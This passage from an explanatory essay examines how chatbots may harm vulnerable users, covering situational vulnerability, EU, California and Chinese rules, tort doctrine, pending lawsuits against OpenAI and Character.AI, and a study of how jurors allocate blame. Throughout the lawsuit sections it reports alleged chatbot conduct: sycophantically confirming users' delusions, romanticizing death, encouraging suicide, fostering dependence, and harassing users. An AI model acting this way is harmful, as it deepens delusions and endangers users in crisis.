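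In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to chatbots. They want companies and regulators to respond to vulnerable situations instead of vulnerable groups. A situation combines the user's condition, the subject of the conversation, how the relationship is developing, and the setting, such as whether the chatbot has a memory or a human ever checks on it. The same person's risk can therefore change from one conversation to the next.

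They begin their case against group rules with a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. Rules for older people, the chronically ill and the isolated could all apply, and they could conflict. A list of groups can also never be complete, and it misses someone who was fine in January but lost a job in March. People in the listed groups may feel stigmatized, or may learn which facts to hide from the chatbot.

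Xu and colleagues also reject uniform restrictions, such as refusing to discuss self-harm with anyone or removing all warmth from replies. Some isolated users get real support from chatbots, and if they lose that support they may move to less regulated chatbots. A colder chatbot could also do the same damage if it is available without limit and keeps agreeing with the user.

A chatbot following this approach would look for a pattern in the conversation, which doesn't require determining whether the user has psychosis. If a user keeps asking it to confirm that the neighbors are plotting, it should acknowledge the fear without adding to the story, and suggest checking with someone else.

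Xu and colleagues make an exception for minors. They think the main danger to a child is learning what a relationship is from thousands of ordinary conversations with AI, which no single conversation would reveal. Children therefore need more protection from the start. Xu and colleagues would also let membership in other groups raise the level of protection, as long as it never decides by itself whether someone may use the product.

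The approach fits the evidence about who comes to harm fairly well. A rule for people with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, for example, would have missed nearly everyone in Morrin's first-hand reports. The approach is also close to the joint-cause view, because the probability of harm depends on the whole combination of factors. It is compatible with the produced-vulnerability view too, because it includes situations that create new vulnerability, the pathogenic kind that Rogers and colleagues describe.

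Detecting situations is no easier than detecting illnesses, though, and would still produce the false alarms that come with any search for rare conditions. Two of the proposals are also in tension. Xu and colleagues say that growing dependence is visible only across many conversations, but they don't want the system to keep a lasting classification of the user. To detect that a man has stopped mentioning his sister, a chatbot has to keep information from earlier conversations, which means starting a file on him, even if the file contains no diagnosis.

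### Which idea the laws follow

Article 5(1) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Point (a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques on anyone. Point (b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behavior, intentionally or not, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

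Point (a) places the risk in the system. Point (b) is structured like the joint-cause view, since it requires both a vulnerability and a system that exploits it, but it defines vulnerability by a list. That list would probably cover a man with bipolar disorder, through disability, but probably not a man who had been healthy until he stopped sleeping last week. It is also unclear whether either point covers ordinary sycophancy, which can arise as a side effect of training and may strengthen a belief without leading to any harmful decision.

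California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, signed in October 2025, bases some duties on who the user is and others on what happens in the conversation. For users of any age, operators must have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user, by default at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that it's time to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. The law defines companion chatbots by their capabilities, including sustaining a relationship over many conversations, so it may also cover general-purpose chatbots.

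China's internet regulator went further in its December 2025 draft rules for human-like AI services. The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence and to intervene in extreme cases, with a human taking over the conversation if a user explicitly mentioned suicide. It included special provisions for minors and older people. It also prohibited providers from making the replacement of social contact or the creation of dependence a design goal. Of these rules, this prohibition comes closest to the produced-vulnerability view. The drawback is that companies have to monitor their users' emotional lives.

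California requires a procedure for suicide and self-harm, but none for delusions. A legislator can say fairly precisely what a chatbot should do when a user mentions suicide. It is much harder to write a rule for users who say they have discovered a new law of physics, because a few of the people who say this are physicists.

### Legal doctrines about people who were already vulnerable

Most of the lawsuits rely on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which had rules about vulnerable victims long before computers. The main American rules fit the three views in different ways.

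| Doctrine | What it means for a vulnerable user | View it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the victim as found | Susceptibility does not excuse a wrongdoer | Joint-cause |
| Aggravation of an existing condition | The defendant pays only for making it worse | Joint-cause, with a discount for the trait |
| Rare allergic-type reactions | The seller may owe nothing if very few people are at risk | Trait |
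| Foreseeable misuse | Misuse excuses the seller only if nobody could have expected it | Joint-cause |
| Substantial factor | The product need not be the only cause | Joint-cause or produced-vulnerability |
| Comparative fault | Carelessness by the user reduces the award | None; it concerns conduct |

The first rule is also called the eggshell-skull rule. In *Vosburg v. Putney*, a Wisconsin case from 1891, a schoolboy lightly kicked a classmate whose leg was already damaged, and the classmate lost the use of it. The court held the boy liable for the whole injury, although a healthy leg would hardly have bruised. California's standard jury instructions likewise require jurors to compensate an unusually susceptible person in full, even if a normally healthy person would not have suffered a similar injury.

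This rule weakens the trait view as a defense, but it applies only after the plaintiff has shown that the defendant did something wrong. For purely emotional harm, California courts have also asked whether a normally constituted person could have coped. A defendant pays only for making an existing condition worse, not for the condition itself. If a chatbot brought on an episode that would otherwise have come five years later, the damages should reflect those five years.

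Under product liability law, a seller generally has to warn about an ingredient if a substantial number of people are allergic to it and wouldn't expect to find it in the product. The worse the reaction, the smaller that number can be. Abacavir would easily meet this test, but chatbots are harder to classify. Scott Alexander's lowest estimate is one new case of psychosis a year for every 100,000 people, which is a tiny share but would mean 12,000 new cases a year among 1.2 billion users.

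The allergy rule fits the trait view because it treats the reaction as a peculiarity of the consumer. But it suits chatbots badly. A warning helps people who know they are allergic, and many people in the early stages of psychosis don't know they are ill. A user may also spend weeks giving a chatbot evidence that something is wrong, and a chatbot, unlike a jar of peanut butter, can respond to it.

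Misuse is a defense in California only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's terms of use weaken this defense, because a company that forbids using its chatbot for self-harm has presumably thought of the possibility. OpenAI can still argue that it did not foresee a particular way around its safeguards.

A plaintiff must also prove causation. In California, the defendant's conduct has to be a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. It doesn't have to be the only cause, so jurors can accept that Adam Raine had been suicidal for years and still find that ChatGPT contributed to his death. But conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so the strongest legal argument for the trait view is that the user would have died anyway.

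Suicide also makes causation harder to prove, because courts traditionally treated it as an independent act that broke the chain of causation. California courts have made an exception where the defendant's negligence caused a mental condition that led to an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. A family relying on that exception has to show that the interaction with the AI caused the user's condition, which is close to the produced-vulnerability view.

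Comparative fault reduces a plaintiff's award by the plaintiff's own share of the blame. Lewontin's objection to dividing one result between interacting causes doesn't directly apply here, because jurors compare how badly people behaved, not how much each cause contributed. A genetic risk of psychosis is no one's fault, so it should not reduce an award. Ignoring repeated warnings might reduce it, although a jury would have to decide how much care to expect from someone who was 16 or delusional.

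### What courts have decided so far

The largest group of cases is in San Francisco. In February, the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together several suits, including one by Allan Brooks. There were twelve at that point, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and 33 by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. These procedural steps don't determine whether ChatGPT harmed anyone.

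A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Strict liability, which can make a company pay for a defect even if it was careful, generally applies only to products. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service." The families argue that design choices, such as favoring emotional intimacy over safety, are product defects.

The best-known ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida about a teenager who died by suicide after using Character.AI. The judge let most of the claims proceed. In a passage quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the judge treated the app as a product so far as the claims arise from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." National Law Review reads this as deciding that the chatbot was a product for those claims, while Mondaq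 describes the question as still open. The parties settled before the court decided whether the claims were true.

The distinction between an app's features and its expression is difficult to apply to sycophancy. A missing age check is clearly a feature of the app. A reply that tells a user he is a genius is expression, but the tendency to write such replies comes from training. Where a court draws the line could determine whether jurors consider the conversations that matter most to the joint-cause and produced-vulnerability views.

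The plaintiffs describe the user differently. A suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, comes close to the produced-vulnerability view. His father describes a bright, religious boy who used ChatGPT for schoolwork. The complaint alleges that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot took on the role of a philosophy mentor, introduced dark ideas unprompted and later romanticized death. A California man with bipolar disorder, who sued in San Francisco in July 2026, makes a joint-cause claim instead. He told ChatGPT about his intense delusions and, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, alleges that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. No court has decided whether either account is true.

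*Lyons v. OpenAI* concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself after months of conversation with ChatGPT. His estate alleges that the chatbot confirmed his fear that his family was spying on him. In the complaint, quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, the estate describes a delusional world that he "was more than ready to believe," but also claims that the deaths would not have occurred without ChatGPT. These claims are consistent on the joint-cause view, and under the rule of taking the victim as found, Soelberg's readiness to believe would not excuse the company.

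OpenAI asked the federal court to pause or dismiss the case because the mother's estate was already suing in state court. On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused, without deciding whether the allegations were true. One of his reasons was that a company's duty to warn depends on which risk it knew or should have known about, and the risk that Soelberg would harm himself may differ from the risk that he would harm his mother. Finding that a company could foresee one kind of harm would therefore not settle whether it could foresee another.

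Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that on the same day, a state judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended until at least May 6. His ex-girlfriend alleged that he used ChatGPT to harass her and that it fueled his delusions about her. The judge didn't have to decide what had caused the delusions, because OpenAI controlled the account.

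The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026 also rely less on the causes of individual illnesses. Their main allegation, as Bernard and Hendrix explain, is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. The attorneys general cite the app's age ratings of 12 and 13, guardrails that were easy to get around, and sycophancy that they say was meant to build dependence. This claim depends on what the company said and knew, so a user's psychiatric history matters much less. The eight suits share lawyers and long passages of text, but the states filed them separately, so nine state courts, including one hearing a similar suit that Florida brought in June, could reach different answers.

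### The social media verdicts and settlement

Courts have gone further with social media. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman. She said that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health struggles (Fortune, 2026). According to Newsday, the jurors also found that each company knew its platform could be dangerous for minors and failed to warn adequately. They awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026).

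The verdict shows that a jury can hold a company responsible without deciding that it was the only cause. The word "exacerbated" implies that there was already something to make worse. The 70% is Meta's share of what the two companies owe, so it doesn't measure how much of her depression came from Instagram.

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta. The case alleged that the company knowingly harmed children's mental health, according to Good Morning America (2026). In August Meta settled with most of the remaining states. The main agreement covers 47 states and is worth up to $17.1 billion, and a separate one with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta guaranteed about 70% of the money. The rest depends on what its rivals do, according to The Star's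 *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reports that the court has since entered the judgment, making the terms binding.

The terms of Meta's settlement with the states show where the parties were willing to place the burden, though a settlement is not a finding that the allegations were true. Teenagers get a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and no notifications during school hours. These measures protect users by age group and work by limiting exposure. They don't cover a 19-year-old with an eating disorder, and a 15-year-old could still see harmful videos for two hours a day. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

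### Where jurors put the blame

Jurors in a chatbot case may want to blame the chatbot, but the law doesn't allow this because an AI system is not a legal person and can't pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign that blame. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. After learning that the AI could not bear fault, they divided the fault again among the other three.

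Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks in both cases, 36% put some blame on the AI in at least one. Three of them started with the same division in the manuscript case and then went in different directions:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror who moved the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
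| Juror who scaled up everyone's share | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror who moved blame away from the company | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

How often blame "leaked" to the victim or the user depends on who should take on the AI's share. If the company should absorb all of it, blame leaked in 71 of 97 judgments (73%). If everyone else's share should grow in proportion, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The first standard assumes that a company should answer for its AI much as an employer answers for an employee, which is reasonable but contested. Some of the 27% may be ordinary inconsistency, since people asked to divide blame twice rarely give exactly the same numbers.

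None of the four cases involved a mental illness that a chatbot had helped to cause, so the percentages may not apply to the real lawsuits. But the shift could matter more there, because the user and the victim are often the same person. Suppose jurors in a $1 million case assign 30% of the fault to the user, 50% to the company and 20% to the chatbot. If the chatbot's share is added to the company's, the family gets $700,000. If it is divided between the user and the company in proportion to their own shares, the user's share rises to 37.5% and the family gets $625,000. If it is all added to the user's, the family gets $500,000, or nothing in a state that bars recovery when the victim is at least 50% at fault.

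Nguyen and colleagues also told some participants about legal thresholds like that one and showed them how much each division of fault would pay. Few changed their answers enough to cross a threshold. Jurors might therefore leave a family with no compensation without meaning to punish it. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Companies can still argue about whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the user was at fault, so the rule does not determine how jurors divide the blame.

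### The argument from control and monitoring

Moral responsibility can differ from legal responsibility. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues argue that companies are morally responsible for harms that a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen and taken steps to prevent. They compare a chatbot with a novel and a video game. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people reported suicides among young men who had read it. Goethe could not watch his readers or change their copies. Game developers have more responsibility than a novelist because they can see how people play and release updates.

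Chatbot companies only partly control what is said in a conversation, because the user helps to write it. Voinea and colleagues argue that this doesn't reduce the companies' responsibility, because a company can monitor conversations as they happen and change the chatbot at any time. For example, when the makers of the companion app Replika found that its chatbots were sexually harassing users, they reduced its capacity for erotic role-play.

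Voinea and colleagues' second argument is that if a chatbot's design weakens people's ability to keep fiction and reality apart, the company can't dismiss the result as the user's mistake. A chatbot that writes "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday" encourages the user to treat a fiction as a relationship. Memory, flattery and an interface that looks like a text message from a friend have a similar effect. They recommend clearer reminders that the chatbot is fictional, limits on memory and personalization, outside audits, and withdrawal of the product if serious harms keep recurring despite these efforts.

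One reply appeals to users' autonomy. Voinea and colleagues describe Ayrin, a 28-year-old who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo, chose his personality, and says she doesn't actually believe he is real. Treating her as a victim of the design seems condescending. But the reply is much less convincing when the user is delusional, as Soelberg was when he believed that his mother was spying on him. Respect for autonomy is therefore a good reason to leave most adults' conversations with chatbots alone, but it is a weak argument for letting a chatbot agree with someone who is paranoid.

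Privacy is a more serious objection, because monitoring is part of the argument. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and they might stop if a company scanned every message for signs of madness. If monitoring creates responsibility, a company might also prefer not to monitor. On this last point, Voinea and colleagues argue that companies can foresee general kinds of harm, such as dependence, without reading anyone's messages. They acknowledge that automated monitoring often misreads sarcasm and context.

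Xu and colleagues would limit the loss of privacy by having the system infer only what it needs for the next reply. A safer model reduces the loss further, because a chatbot that declines to endorse anyone's persecutory beliefs doesn't have to send a report about the people who hold them. Privacy is therefore a stronger objection to detection than to changes in the model.

### Cause, ability and duty

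The three views are about what caused the harm. Responsibility also depends on who could have prevented it and who had a duty to, and these may be different parties. Suppose a man has a manic breakdown after months of talking to a chatbot that a friend recommended. He had posted some of the conversations online, and his psychiatrist had noticed that he was getting worse.

| | Contributed to the breakdown | Could have helped to prevent it | Had a duty to try |
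|---|---|---|---|
| The friend | Yes, by recommending the chatbot | Not knowingly | No |
| A stranger who read his posts | No | Perhaps | Usually not in law |
| His psychiatrist | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| The company | The three views disagree | Probably, if the model could have answered differently | Disputed |

A company could have a duty even if the trait view were entirely right about this man. A lifeguard doesn't cause a swimmer's heart attack, but still has to pull him out of the water. If the company could see that the man was in crisis and could easily have directed him to help, the origin of his illness would not excuse it for doing nothing. Its duty would come from its position and from what it had led him to expect.

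The produced-vulnerability view doesn't settle who is responsible either. If a chatbot made a healthy person ill in its first months on the market, in a way no one could reasonably have anticipated, the company would have caused the harm without being to blame for it. That excuse gets weaker as reports accumulate, so keeping the same design three years later could be negligent.

Strict liability makes some companies pay for harm even when they weren't at fault. In a 1944 California case about an exploding soda bottle, Justice Roger Traynor argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among all its customers, while an injured person can't. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this reasoning also applies to most AI companies. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software and medically recognized psychological harm, impose strict liability for products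 released after December 9, 2026. A claimant will still have to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.
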